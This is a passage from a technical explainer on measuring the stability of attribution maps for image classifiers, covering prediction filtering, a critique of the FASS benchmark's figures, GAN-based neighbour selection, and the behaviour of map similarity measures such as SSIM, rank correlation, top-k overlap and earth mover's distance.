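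Another choice is to discard every pair of images whose top class differs. The retention rate is the share of pairs that remain. This filter removes the comparison between "cat" and "dog", but it also removes the images on which the classifier is most fragile, so the score describes only the others. The filter is also crude, because it discards the ice cream photograph after a tiny change but keeps a pair in which the top class's probability fell from 0.95 to 0.35. Which pairs remain also depends on how specific the classes are. ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, so a switch between two terriers removes a pair that the filter would have kept if the classifier had a single "dog" class.

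A stricter filter also requires the class score or the probability to stay within a tolerance. These two requirements can give different results. If two classes have scores of 5 and 3, the top class has a probability of 0.88. If the other score rises to 4.9, the top score is unchanged but its probability drops to 0.52. Conversely, the top class's lead can shrink from 10 to 5 while its probability only drops from 0.99995 to 0.993. A tolerance on the gap between the top two scores would detect both changes. However, any tolerance discards more pairs, and its size can also change the result. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar filter on the class alone and leave open how a confidence tolerance would affect stability scores.

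A classifier may use different evidence even when its predicted class and confidence stay the same. In *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues give an example with a small two-class network. The network assigned all the slightly altered copies of a data point to the original's class, but its internal representation of some copies was far from that of the original and close to that of the other class. They argue that the explanation should differ in such cases. Large image models may behave similarly. Shifman and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the representation of about 40% of test images in leading models, while the class changed for only a few per cent. The filter therefore rules out a changed decision as the reason for a changed map, but it doesn't rule out other legitimate reasons.

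### How the software filters

Quantus, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, has an option that sets an image's score to "not a number" if the prediction changes. The option is off by default for Max-Sensitivity, which records the largest change in the map over many noisy copies of the image. It is on by default for Relative Input Stability, which relates the change in the map to the change in the image. Anyone who runs both with the default settings may therefore be scoring two different sets of images.

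Quantus' *Tutorial Handle Changes In Predictions* demonstrates the switch on 32 photographs, using 20 noisy copies of each and maps from Integrated Gradients. It prints results for 20 of the photographs, and 8 of those drop out when the switch is on. Those 8 had, perhaps unexpectedly, the more stable maps. Their average change was 0.0047, compared with 0.0074 for the 12 that remained, so filtering made the method look worse. One possible reason is that uncertain predictions produce small attribution values, which can only change by small amounts. The example is tiny, but it shows that filtering can bias the score in either direction.

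The number of transformed copies per image matters too. If each copy has a 97% chance of keeping the class, independently of the others, only 54% of images keep it in all 20 copies. Dropping the whole image after one change therefore gives far lower retention than dropping only the affected copy, so the tester should state which rule applies.

Steady accuracy cannot replace this check. *TIVS* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, spells out why. For $M$ questions with predictions $\hat y_{0,j}$ before the change and $\hat y_{T,j}$ after it, the flip rate is

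$$F(T) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}[\hat y_{T,j} \neq \hat y_{0,j}],$$

and retention is $1 - F(T)$. Accuracy changes only by the difference between the number of wrong answers that become right and the number of right answers that become wrong. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers go each way. Accuracy stays exactly the same, but 120 predictions have changed. With more than two classes, a wrong answer can also turn into another wrong answer, which accuracy never registers.

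### How filtering can reverse a ranking

Suppose we test two classifiers on the same 1,000 images with the same attribution method. A map passes if its similarity to the original map is above a threshold.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions kept | 950 | 300 |
| Predictions kept and map passes | 665 | 270 |
| Retention | 95% | 30% |
| Filtered score (passes among kept predictions) | 70% | 90% |
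| Joint rate (passes among all images) | 66.5% | 27% |

B does better on the filtered score but much worse on the joint rate. The filtered score is the chance that the map stayed stable on an image whose prediction stayed the same. A doctor who relies on both the prediction and the map needs the joint rate, which is the chance that both stayed stable. For B it is only 27%.

B can have a higher filtered score even if its maps are less stable than A's on the same images. Suppose B kept its prediction only on 300 easy images, and A kept its prediction on all of those too. If 285 of A's maps pass there, A scores 95% on the images where B scores 90%. A's other 380 passes come from 650 harder images, a rate of 58%, which lowers its filtered score to 70%. When comparing classifiers, it therefore helps to add a score for the images on which both kept their predictions. Comparisons of two attribution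 methods on the same classifier don't need this correction, because retention depends only on the classifier and the transformation.

A stability test should report retention, the filtered score and the joint rate together. The joint rate needs no extra measurement because it is the product of the other two. If the filtered score is an average similarity instead of a pass rate, the product is still valid and counts every changed prediction as a similarity of zero. The joint rate is not enough by itself, because a value of 66.5% could come from a classifier that keeps every prediction but has stable maps only 66.5% of the time, or from one that keeps only 66.5% of its predictions but has stable maps for all of those.

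Pass rates also depend on the threshold. *CAMEO* (2026), a paper on diagnosing skin conditions, compared Grad-CAM maps for 3,000 images before and after adding faint noise. It flagged an image as unstable if the similarity between its two maps fell below 0.7, which happened for 24.8% of the images. The median similarity was 0.766, so a threshold at that value would have flagged half of them. Reporting the pass rate at several thresholds shows how much it depends on the threshold chosen.

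### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar built their 2026 benchmark, the Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), around this filter. They tested Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LIME on four classifiers pretrained on ImageNet: ResNet50, DenseNet121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 40,000 images from ImageNet, up to 30,000 from COCO and 10,000 from CIFAR-10, a ten-class dataset whose 32×32-pixel images they enlarged to 224×224.

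They applied five transformations, each at one fixed size:

- a rotation of 15 degrees
- a horizontal shift of 20 pixels
- brightness multiplied by 1.5
- random noise with a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1
- JPEG compression at quality 40

Three datasets, four classifiers, four attribution methods and five transformations make 240 combinations. For each combination, FASS compares the pairs that pass the filter using SSIM, Spearman's rank correlation and the Jaccard index. SSIM compares local spatial patterns, and the Jaccard index measures the overlap of the 100 highest values out of 150,528. FASS rescales the rank correlation from [−1, 1] to [0, 1], and the overall score is the unweighted average of the three measures.

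| Method | SSIM, ImageNet | Rank correlation (rescaled), ImageNet | Top-100 overlap, ImageNet | FASS, ImageNet | FASS, CIFAR-10 | FASS, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

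Grad-CAM came first on all three datasets. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its coarse grid smooths out local effects before they can alter the pixel ranking. They also conclude that geometric changes disturb maps more than intensity changes do, and that the choice of attribution method matters more than the choice of classifier.

The rescaling makes some of these scores look better than they are. A random order scores 0.5, so LIME's 0.582 corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of 0.16. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe LIME's ranking as comparatively well preserved, which is generous for a value so close to chance. This component still adds about 0.17 to the overall score when two maps have unrelated rankings.

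### Problems in the FASS figures

The supplement to Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gives retention for each classifier. Averaged over the four classifiers, it looks like this:

| Dataset | Rotation | Shift | Brightness | Noise | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 55% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 71% | under 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35% | about 0.2% | about 2% | 20% | under 0.1% |
| COCO | 58% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 76% | 3% |

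Over all datasets, only about 0.1% of predictions stayed the same after a 20-pixel shift. Ordinary classifiers are far more consistent. *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020), for instance, reports 86% to 89% agreement for versions of ResNet50 between random diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. Zhang found 88.1% agreement between random shifts of the small CIFAR images for a network trained without shifted images, so image size doesn't explain the low figure either.

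Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suspect that the black strip the shift leaves at the edge is the cause. The strip covers about 9% of the picture, but a 15-degree rotation blackens about 10%, in the corners, and 55% of the ImageNet predictions stayed the same after that rotation. Chance alone should also produce more than 0.1% agreement on COCO, where the classifiers choose between 80 outputs. Two unrelated predictions spread evenly over 80 classes agree 1.25% of the time, and more often if some classes are more popular. For the rate to be below 0.1%, the shift would have to move nearly every image into classes that the classifiers rarely chose before. An error in processing or recording the predictions is more likely, though neither the paper nor its supplement identifies one.

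Other figures contradict each other:

- The paper puts the smallest number of retained pairs in any combination at 553. But a retention rate below 0.1% leaves fewer than 40 of the 40,000 ImageNet pictures.
- It gives an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet. That is the average for rotation and noise alone. Over all five transformations it is about 25%, and the averages for the other two datasets do include all five.
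- It gives an average retention of 30.9% for rotation, while the supplement's twelve values average 49.3%. The lower number results if the four ImageNet values count as zero. The paper's stated range for rotation does start at 0.0, although the lowest value in the supplement is 20.8%.
- It gives Grad-CAM an average of 0.722 on ImageNet, but also names ResNet50 as the lowest of the four classifiers, with 0.790, and ConvNeXt-Tiny as the highest, with 0.829. An average cannot lie below all of its parts. The supplement's values average 0.811.

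The last discrepancy affects the order of the datasets. In the supplement, Grad-CAM averages 0.637 on CIFAR-10 and 0.705 on COCO, so CIFAR-10 comes last. The paper reverses the two, with 0.717 on CIFAR-10 and 0.671 on COCO.

Two of the three datasets are also a poor fit for the classifiers. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar kept the 1,000 ImageNet classes for CIFAR-10 and replaced the last layer with a new 80-output layer for COCO, without fine-tuning on either dataset. They argue that the mismatch doesn't matter because the same layer handles both images of a pair. That makes the two images comparable, but an untrained layer's outputs don't correspond to real categories, so the maps for COCO explain arbitrary numbers. Retention is also hard to interpret, because an untrained layer can reach a high rate by giving most pictures the same output. Under rotation, ResNet50 kept 88.1% of its predictions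 on COCO and only 58.8% on ImageNet, the data it was trained for.

Comparing the maps without aligning them lowers some methods' scores more than others. Gajjar's description of the code lists the same three comparisons as the paper. A 15-degree rotation moves the content at the middle of each edge by about 29 pixels, slightly less than the width of one Grad-CAM cell, so two smooth Grad-CAM maps still overlap a great deal. A finely speckled map from Integrated Gradients will hardly match its rotated copy, even if it rotated exactly with the image.

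### Which FASS findings survive

The best evidence in FASS comes from noise on ImageNet. Noise needs no alignment, the classifiers suit the pictures, and about 71% of the pairs remained. Grad-CAM had the highest score with every classifier:

| Classifier | Retention | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 70.1% | 0.877 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.470 |
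| DenseNet121 | 70.5% | 0.915 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.490 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 71.3% | 0.897 | 0.613 | 0.568 | 0.470 |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.0% | 0.822 | 0.768 | 0.626 | 0.570 |

Grad-CAM also led in all eight noise tests on the other datasets and in all twelve rotation tests. It lost only two of the 60 comparisons, both for shifts on CIFAR-10, where hardly any pairs were left. Its lead over these three methods under noise therefore looks reliable, at least by this score, although it is small over Integrated Gradients with ViT-B/16.

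An independent test agrees on that point but puts Grad-CAM's first place in perspective. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, used a ViT-B/16 and 92 images that it had classified as beagles or school buses. They applied seven mild changes, kept only pairs with an unchanged top class, and aligned the maps. They then measured the overlap between the most important regions, as the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together. For Grad-CAM and three other methods, the results for beagles were:

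| Change | Images kept, of 43 | LeGrad | Chefer's relevance | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 5% of the intensity range | 43 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 41 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 34 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Shift by 2 pixels | 40 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Shift by 4 pixels | 37 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

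Across both classes and all seven changes, Grad-CAM scored better than Integrated Gradients in all 14 comparisons. It scored worse than both LeGrad and Chefer's relevance, two methods for vision transformers, in all 14, and ranked fifth of six methods in 12. Grad-CAM was the most stable of the four methods in FASS, but that does not make it the most stable method available. Tredowicz and colleagues also print the number of retained images next to each score, which shows differences between classes. The same JPEG compression eliminated 9 of the 43 beagle images but only 1 of the 49 school bus images.

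The FASS comparison between geometric and intensity changes is much weaker. So few pairs are left for shifts, brightness and JPEG that it effectively compares rotation with noise, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar point out. In the supplement, rotation gave the lower score in all 16 combinations of method and classifier on ImageNet but in only 7 of 16 on CIFAR-10, which contradicts their claim that the difference is consistent. The missing alignment also lowers the rotation scores by an unknown amount. The aligned tests by Tětková and Hansen are better evidence that geometric changes disturb maps more than intensity changes do.

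The claim that the attribution method matters more than the classifier is only loosely true. The paper compares a gap of 0.21 between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients with a gap of at most 0.09 between classifiers. In the supplement, however, Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 averages 0.555 with ResNet50 and 0.719 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a difference of 0.16. Selection bias also affects comparisons between classifiers. On rotated ImageNet pictures, Grad-CAM scored 0.762 with ViT-B/16 and 0.726 with ResNet50, but ViT-B/16 kept only 35.7% of its predictions, compared with 58.8% for ResNet50. Multiplying score by retention reverses the order, giving 0.27 for ViT-B/16 and 0.43 for ResNet50.

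The filter is older than FASS. Agarwal and colleagues present a 2018 formula by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that includes only neighbours with the same predicted class, and they use the same condition in their own scores. FASS's more useful contribution is to report retention beside the stability scores, which also makes it possible to detect its problems.

### Choosing neighbours by the classifier's output

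Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to how testers choose the altered images. Two pictures may look alike to a person but be very different to the classifier, especially if it is badly trained. In one of their examples, the classifier mislabeled about 50% of copies with random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel, and 85% with noise of up to 0.06. A stability score based on such copies depends heavily on the classifier's fragility, which Kiourti and colleagues want to separate from the attribution method's.

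They call an altered image $\tilde x$ similar to $x$ if the score $F_y$ of the original top class changes little and the image stays within some distance:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad \|\tilde x - x\|_2 \le \rho.$$

Their metric, Output Similarity-based Robustness (OSR), is the average distance between the original map and the maps of such images:

$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\|e(x) - e(\tilde x)\|_2.$$

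Lower values mean more stable maps. Like the filter with a tolerance described above, this measure limits how much the class score can change, but the tester searches for images within the tolerance instead of discarding those outside it.

Kiourti and colleagues use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to find them. A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator learns to tell those pictures from real ones. The "real" pictures are about 1,500 copies of the one image under test, so the generator learns to produce near-copies of it. Two extra terms in the generator's training objective encourage it to keep the predicted class and control how far the class score moves. Each test image needs its own GAN, which takes about 46 seconds to train for a CIFAR-10 picture and about 3 minutes for a 224×224 chest X-ray.

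Kiourti and colleagues ran the test on handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, with one well-trained and one badly trained classifier for each. The well-trained classifiers were 99.1%, 83.9% and 94.5% accurate. The badly trained ones, which had gone through the training data only once or twice, were about 69%, 56.9% and 76.5% accurate. For comparison, they also computed an existing sensitivity metric, which selects nearby images of the same predicted class from the dataset.

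The existing metric ranked the attribution methods differently depending on the classifier. Switching from the good classifier to the bad one moved SmoothGrad from second place to first on the digits, Integrated Gradients from last to fourth on CIFAR-10, and Guided Backpropagation from third to last on the X-rays. OSR ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers on each dataset.

A metric that isolates the attribution method should keep the methods in the same order, but the constant order could also come from the scale of the maps. OSR compares raw map values, so halving every value in a method's maps would halve its OSR without changing what the maps show. If the methods' values typically differ in size, that alone could keep the order constant. Rescaling all maps to a common range before comparing them would settle this. Kiourti and colleagues did not include Grad-CAM, so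 its place in the order is unknown.

As printed, Kiourti and colleagues' formula for the GAN's class-score term gives the largest penalty when the score hasn't changed and no penalty once the score has dropped by $\delta$ or more. With an original score of 12 and $\delta = 5$, a copy that scores 12 gets a penalty of 5, a copy that scores 9 gets 2, and a copy that scores 7 or less gets none. This pushes the copies away from the original, although the definition limits how far they can go. Kiourti and colleagues choose a large $\delta$ to find as wide a range of images as possible, and they rely on the class term to stop the drift. The images they generated did stay within $\delta$, but their quality fell as the difference in score grew.

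A GAN trained on copies of one picture may also produce only a small part of the images that meet the definition, and the method doesn't measure how much it misses. Because the copies depend on the classifier, two classifiers are never tested on the same images. A tolerance on only the top class's score also ignores the other classes, whose scores can rise until the decision is nearly a tie. Training for 1,000 X-rays would take about 50 hours for each classifier. The generated pictures don't correspond to any known event, such as a tilted patient or a dimmer lamp, so a hospital can't use a good OSR to predict how stable its maps will be under those changes.

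Kiourti and colleagues also measured faithfulness, using a score they call fidelity. They replaced random sets of pixels with a neutral value and checked whether the total importance of each set matched the resulting drop in the classifier's output. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method by OSR but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradients were less stable and had higher fidelity. Guided Backpropagation also combined high stability with low faithfulness in Tětková and Hansen's geometric tests. Kiourti and colleagues ask whether there is a general trade-off between stability and faithfulness, but three datasets and a handful of methods are too few to establish whether there is one.

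## Comparing two maps

After aligning the maps and checking the prediction, the tester measures how similar the maps are. Each similarity measure responds to some changes and ignores others, so the same two maps can look nearly identical on one measure and unrelated on another. In the formulas below, $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two maps' values at position $i$, and $n$ is the number of positions compared.

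### Measures that work position by position

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the maps. L2 distance is the square root of the sum of those squares:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2, \qquad L_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - b_i)^2}.$$

Both are 0 for identical maps and above 0 if any value differs, even when the pattern is the same. Neither has a fixed upper limit, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the range of values in the maps.

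Cosine similarity, which the shift example used, ignores overall strength: doubling every value in one map doesn't change it. Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each map's mean, $\bar a$ or $\bar b$, so it also ignores a constant added to a whole map:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(b_i - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i - \bar b)^2}}.$$

Pearson correlation runs from −1 for opposite patterns through 0 for no linear relation to 1 for a perfect match. In *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016) studied measures that compare predictions of where people look with recorded eye movements. They point out that Pearson correlation is symmetric, so it can't distinguish a map that lost a region from one that gained a region.

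Spearman rank correlation replaces each value with its rank and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Equal values each get the average of their ranks. Changes that keep the order, such as squaring all the values of a non-negative map, don't affect the score. Every position has the same weight, even the unimportant ones.

None of these measures depends on which positions are neighbours. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that shuffling the pixels of both maps in the same way doesn't change two other pointwise measures. The same shuffle also leaves Pearson correlation unchanged, although the paper describes it as a measure of spatial structure.

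### Measures that use regions or distances

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps. For each window,

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1}{\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{ab} + c_2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance within the window, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares the average level and the second compares the pattern. Software slides the window across the maps and averages the results. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses SSIM for images because they are spatial, and rank correlations for tables of data. It gives the range of SSIM as 0 to 1, as do Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, but SSIM is negative where two patterns oppose each other.

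Top-k overlap compares only the $k$ highest-valued positions of each map. Some papers report the shared fraction $|S \cap T|/k$, where $S$ and $T$ are the two sets of positions, and others report the Jaccard index $|S \cap T|/|S \cup T|$. Two sets of 100 that share 50 positions score 0.5 on the first and 0.33 on the second. Intersection over union (IoU) applies the Jaccard formula to the regions where each map exceeds a threshold, which may differ in size. Top-k overlap and IoU both ignore everything outside the selected regions and all differences in value within them.

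The centre of mass is the average position, weighted by importance. If $p_i$ is the location of position $i$, the displacement is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\sum_i a_i p_i}{\sum_i a_i} - \frac{\sum_i b_i p_i}{\sum_i b_i} \right\rVert.$$

It gives a distance in pixels, which is easy to interpret, but it reduces each map to a single point.

Earth mover's distance treats the first map as a pile of earth and finds the cheapest way to reshape it into the second. After scaling both maps to sum to 1,

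$$\mathrm{EMD} = \min_{f} \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}\, d_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j f_{ij} = a_i, \quad \sum_i f_{ij} = b_j, \quad f_{ij} \ge 0,$$

where $f_{ij}$ is the amount moved from $i$ to $j$ and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) uses it to compare saliency maps with known correct answers. Bylinskii and colleagues recommend no single measure for every purpose, but they observe that of the eight they studied, only this one takes distance into account. They also warn that it takes a lot of computation. That is a real obstacle with 50,176 pixels but hardly matters on a 7×7 grid.

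### One bright cell, four changes

The table gives each measure's score when a 7×7 Grad-CAM map, with a 1 in the central cell and 0 everywhere else, is compared with four altered versions. In the first, the bright cell moves one cell to the right. In the second, it moves three cells, to the edge. In the third, it stays in place but fades to 0.1. In the fourth, it splits into two cells of 0.5 at the left and right edges. SSIM uses 3×3 windows and its standard constants, and IoU uses the region above half of each map's own maximum.

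| Measure (value for identical maps) | Moves one cell | Moves three cells | Fades to 0.1 | Splits to both edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE (0) | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
| L2 distance (0) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.90 | 1.22 |
| Cosine (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson (1) | −0.02 | −0.02 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Spearman (1) | −0.02 | −0.02 | 1 | −0.03 |
| SSIM (1) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Top-cell overlap (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
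| IoU (1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Centre-of-mass displacement (0) | 32 pixels | 96 pixels | 0 | 0 |
| Earth mover's distance (0) | 32 pixels | 96 pixels | 0 | 96 pixels |

In the first column, the MSE is 2/49 and 47 of the 49 cells agree, but the top-cell overlap is 0 and the correlations are slightly below 0. The displacement shows that the highlight moved by one cell, the smallest step this grid allows.

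Only the last two measures distinguish a move of one cell from a move of three. SSIM rises slightly with the longer move because windows that contain both the old and the new cell score below 0, and the longer move leaves no such windows. The split shows the weakness of the centre of mass, which stays in the middle of the image although nothing there is highlighted any more.

### Why an empty background raises the score

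Most of this map is blank in both versions, and some measures count areas that are blank in both as agreement. SSIM gives a window a perfect score of 1 if both maps are 0 everywhere in that window. In the one-cell move, 13 of the 25 windows are blank in both maps, and they account for the whole score of 0.49.

The same two cells could instead sit in the middle of a 14×14 map, the size that Selvaraju and colleagues obtained from VGG. The highlight still moves by one cell, but SSIM rises to 0.91 and the MSE falls to 0.01. Pearson correlation stays close to 0. A high SSIM or a low MSE may therefore mean only that both maps are mostly empty. A tester can reduce the effect by comparing only positions where at least one of the maps exceeds a threshold.

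In their mammography test, Lago and colleagues reported that heatmaps fluctuated across doses and rotations on all three of their measures (SSIM, MSE and IoU). The lesions in their test images had a radius of 5 mm, smaller than the 7 mm lesions in the detector's training images. If a heatmap marks only a lesion of that size, nearly all of the map is background. A circular region with a 5 mm radius that shifts by 5 mm has an IoU of 0.24 with its old position, while MSE and SSIM over the whole breast would hardly change. Lago and colleagues leave acceptance thresholds to each application, so their results show that the heatmaps vary but not how much variation would be unacceptable.

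### How processing changes the result

Testers often rescale each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In the fading example, this turns the 0.1 back into 1, so all ten measures score the maps as identical and the drop in strength goes undetected. Rescaling is useful because attribution methods produce values of very different sizes. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022), for example, scales every map to an L2 length of 1 before measuring its sensitivity to noise, so that methods are comparable. A tester can compare the rescaled maps and still record the change in strength by separately reporting the ratio of their totals before rescaling, which is 0.1 here.

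Scaling to the range 0 to 1 also makes the map sensitive to a single extreme value. If one pixel rises from 1 to 10, the scaled values of all other pixels fall to a tenth of what they were, even if nothing else in the map changed.

Some Grad-CAM maps are entirely zero, because the weighted sum is negative in every cell and the final ReLU step sets negative values to 0. Rescaling such a map, or computing its cosine similarity or either correlation, requires dividing by zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves an all-zero map at zero when rescaling, but this convention doesn't determine how to score the map. If the bright cell in the example vanishes, the MSE is 0.02 and SSIM is 0.64, both better than the results when it moves by one cell. The correlations are undefined, and if the software skips undefined values when averaging, the worst failures are left out of the score. A tester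 should report how many maps were empty, and count it as a failure when a map vanishes but the prediction doesn't change.

Ties cause a less visible problem. Grad-CAM maps often contain many exact zeros, and LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same value. A popular shortcut for Spearman correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks at position $i$, is correct only if there are no ties. For the one-cell move it gives 0.94 instead of −0.02. Breaking ties in reading order also gives 0.94, because the 47 cells that are blank in both maps receive the same arbitrary ranks each time. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* prints the shortcut but computes the correlation with SciPy, a Python library that handles ties properly.

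Top-k overlap has the same weakness. If a map has only one bright cell, its top 10 cells are that cell and nine arbitrary blank ones. If the software picks the blanks in reading order, it picks the same nine both times, and the two maps share 9 of their top 10 cells even though the only bright cell has moved.

Some methods, including Integrated Gradients, also produce negative values for evidence against the class. Suppose six pixels have the values 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3 in one map, and every sign is flipped in the other. The Spearman correlation is −1 for the signed values but 1 for their absolute values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports the correlation for both. Absolute values are suitable for testing which pixels mattered, but signed values are necessary if the user also sees the direction of the effect. Centre of mass and earth mover's distance need non-negative values,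 so the tester has to apply them to the absolute values or to the positive and negative parts separately.

### Thousands of pixels from 49 numbers

Stretching a 7×7 map to 224×224 pixels changes the scores without adding information. After bilinear interpolation, the Pearson correlation between two maps whose peaks are one cell apart rises from −0.02 to 0.21, because the blurred edges of the peaks overlap.

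Interpolating 7×7 saliency maps to image size also makes the correlation between them look far more precise than it is. For a correlation of 0.2 between two sets of 49 independent values, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.09 to 0.46. A program that treats the 50,176 interpolated pixels as independent will give an interval from 0.19 to 0.21. Even the 49 cells are not fully independent, since neighbouring cells depend on overlapping parts of the image. For intensity changes, which need no alignment, the tester can avoid interpolation by comparing the 7×7 maps directly. To estimate the uncertainty of an average score, the tester should use the number of images as the sample size, not the number of pixels.

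Interpolation affects top-k overlap especially strongly. Some software copies a single-channel map to all three colour channels, as *Playing the network backward* does, which gives 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. Each pixel then appears three times, so the top 100 values cover only about 33 pixels, or 0.07% of the image and about 3% of one 1,024-pixel Grad-CAM cell.

With bilinear interpolation, the highest point of the map lies at the centre of a cell, so the top 33 pixels usually form a small patch around the strongest cell. The measure therefore mainly tests whether the same cell, out of 49, stays strongest. Suppose two cells, 128 pixels apart on an otherwise blank map, have strengths of 1 and 0.85, and a little noise swaps their values. The top-100 overlap drops from 1 to 0, although the Pearson correlation of the 7×7 maps is 0.99 and a person would see almost the same heatmap.

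This may partly explain why Grad-CAM had a very high rank correlation but a low top-100 overlap in the FASS results. Using several larger values of $k$ makes the result less dependent on one cell. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features, which on a 7×7 map are about 2, 5, 10 and 12 cells. Larger regions also overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 25% share a quarter of their positions on average, so each score should be reported with its chance level.

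### Allowing for small movements

Kamath, Mittal and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* (2023) that top-k overlap makes many maps look more fragile than they are. The top pixels in a speckled map may all shift by one or two positions and still mark the same object, but the overlap can fall almost to 0. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, they found that random noise lowered the average overlap of Integrated Gradients maps to 0.54. An attack designed to move the maps' centre of mass lowered it only to 0.56, so harmless noise looked more damaging than a deliberate attack by this measure.

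Their alternative, LENS (locality-sensitive metrics), counts near misses. Let $S$ and $T$ be the top $k$ pixels of the original and new maps, and let $N_w(S)$ be all pixels within a square window that extends $w$ pixels in each direction from a pixel of $S$. The two scores are

$$\text{LENS-recall} = \frac{|N_w(S) \cap T|}{k}, \qquad \text{LENS-precision} = \frac{|S \cap N_w(T)|}{k}.$$

One measure is the share of new top pixels that lie near an old one, and another is the share of old top pixels that lie near a new one. Rank correlation can be computed after replacing each pixel with the average of its window. This averaging provably never increases the L2 distance between two maps, so it can make them look more stable on that measure but never less stable.

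Another variant selects "diverse" pixels by taking the highest-scoring pixel, blocking the window around it, and repeating this $k$ times on the pixels that remain. Kamath and colleagues introduced it because the top pixels often cluster in one small area even when several parts of the image matter.

The table gives their results for a normally trained ResNet50 on ImageNet under random noise, with $k$ = 1,000 and $w$ = 3. DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation for a reference image.

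| Method | Top-1,000 overlap | LENS-recall | LENS-recall, diverse pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Input × Gradients | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Allowing a movement of three pixels more than doubles every score, so much of the apparent instability came from very short moves. But the six methods stay in the same order, so plain overlap would have been enough for a tester who only wanted to rank them.

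The diverse version is harder to justify. It raises LRP's score from 0.25 to 0.75, nearly eliminates the differences between methods, and obscures real damage. In another ImageNet test, using Integrated Gradients on the small network SqueezeNet, LENS-recall was 0.85 under random noise and 0.28 under an attack on the top pixels. With diverse pixels, the scores were 0.87 and 0.73.

This happens because the windows cover much of the image. The images have 227×227 = 51,529 pixels, and 1,000 windows of 7×7 pixels can cover up to 49,000 of them, or 95%. Diverse pixels must be at least four positions apart, so their windows always cover at least about 31%. A new pixel placed at random would therefore count as a match between 31% and 95% of the time. Chance also raises ordinary LENS scores. If the 1,000 top pixels were scattered at random, their windows would cover about 60% of the image, so two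 unrelated speckled maps would score about 0.6, compared with 0.02 for plain overlap. This chance score is lower if the pixels cluster, so a tester has to measure it for the maps being compared.

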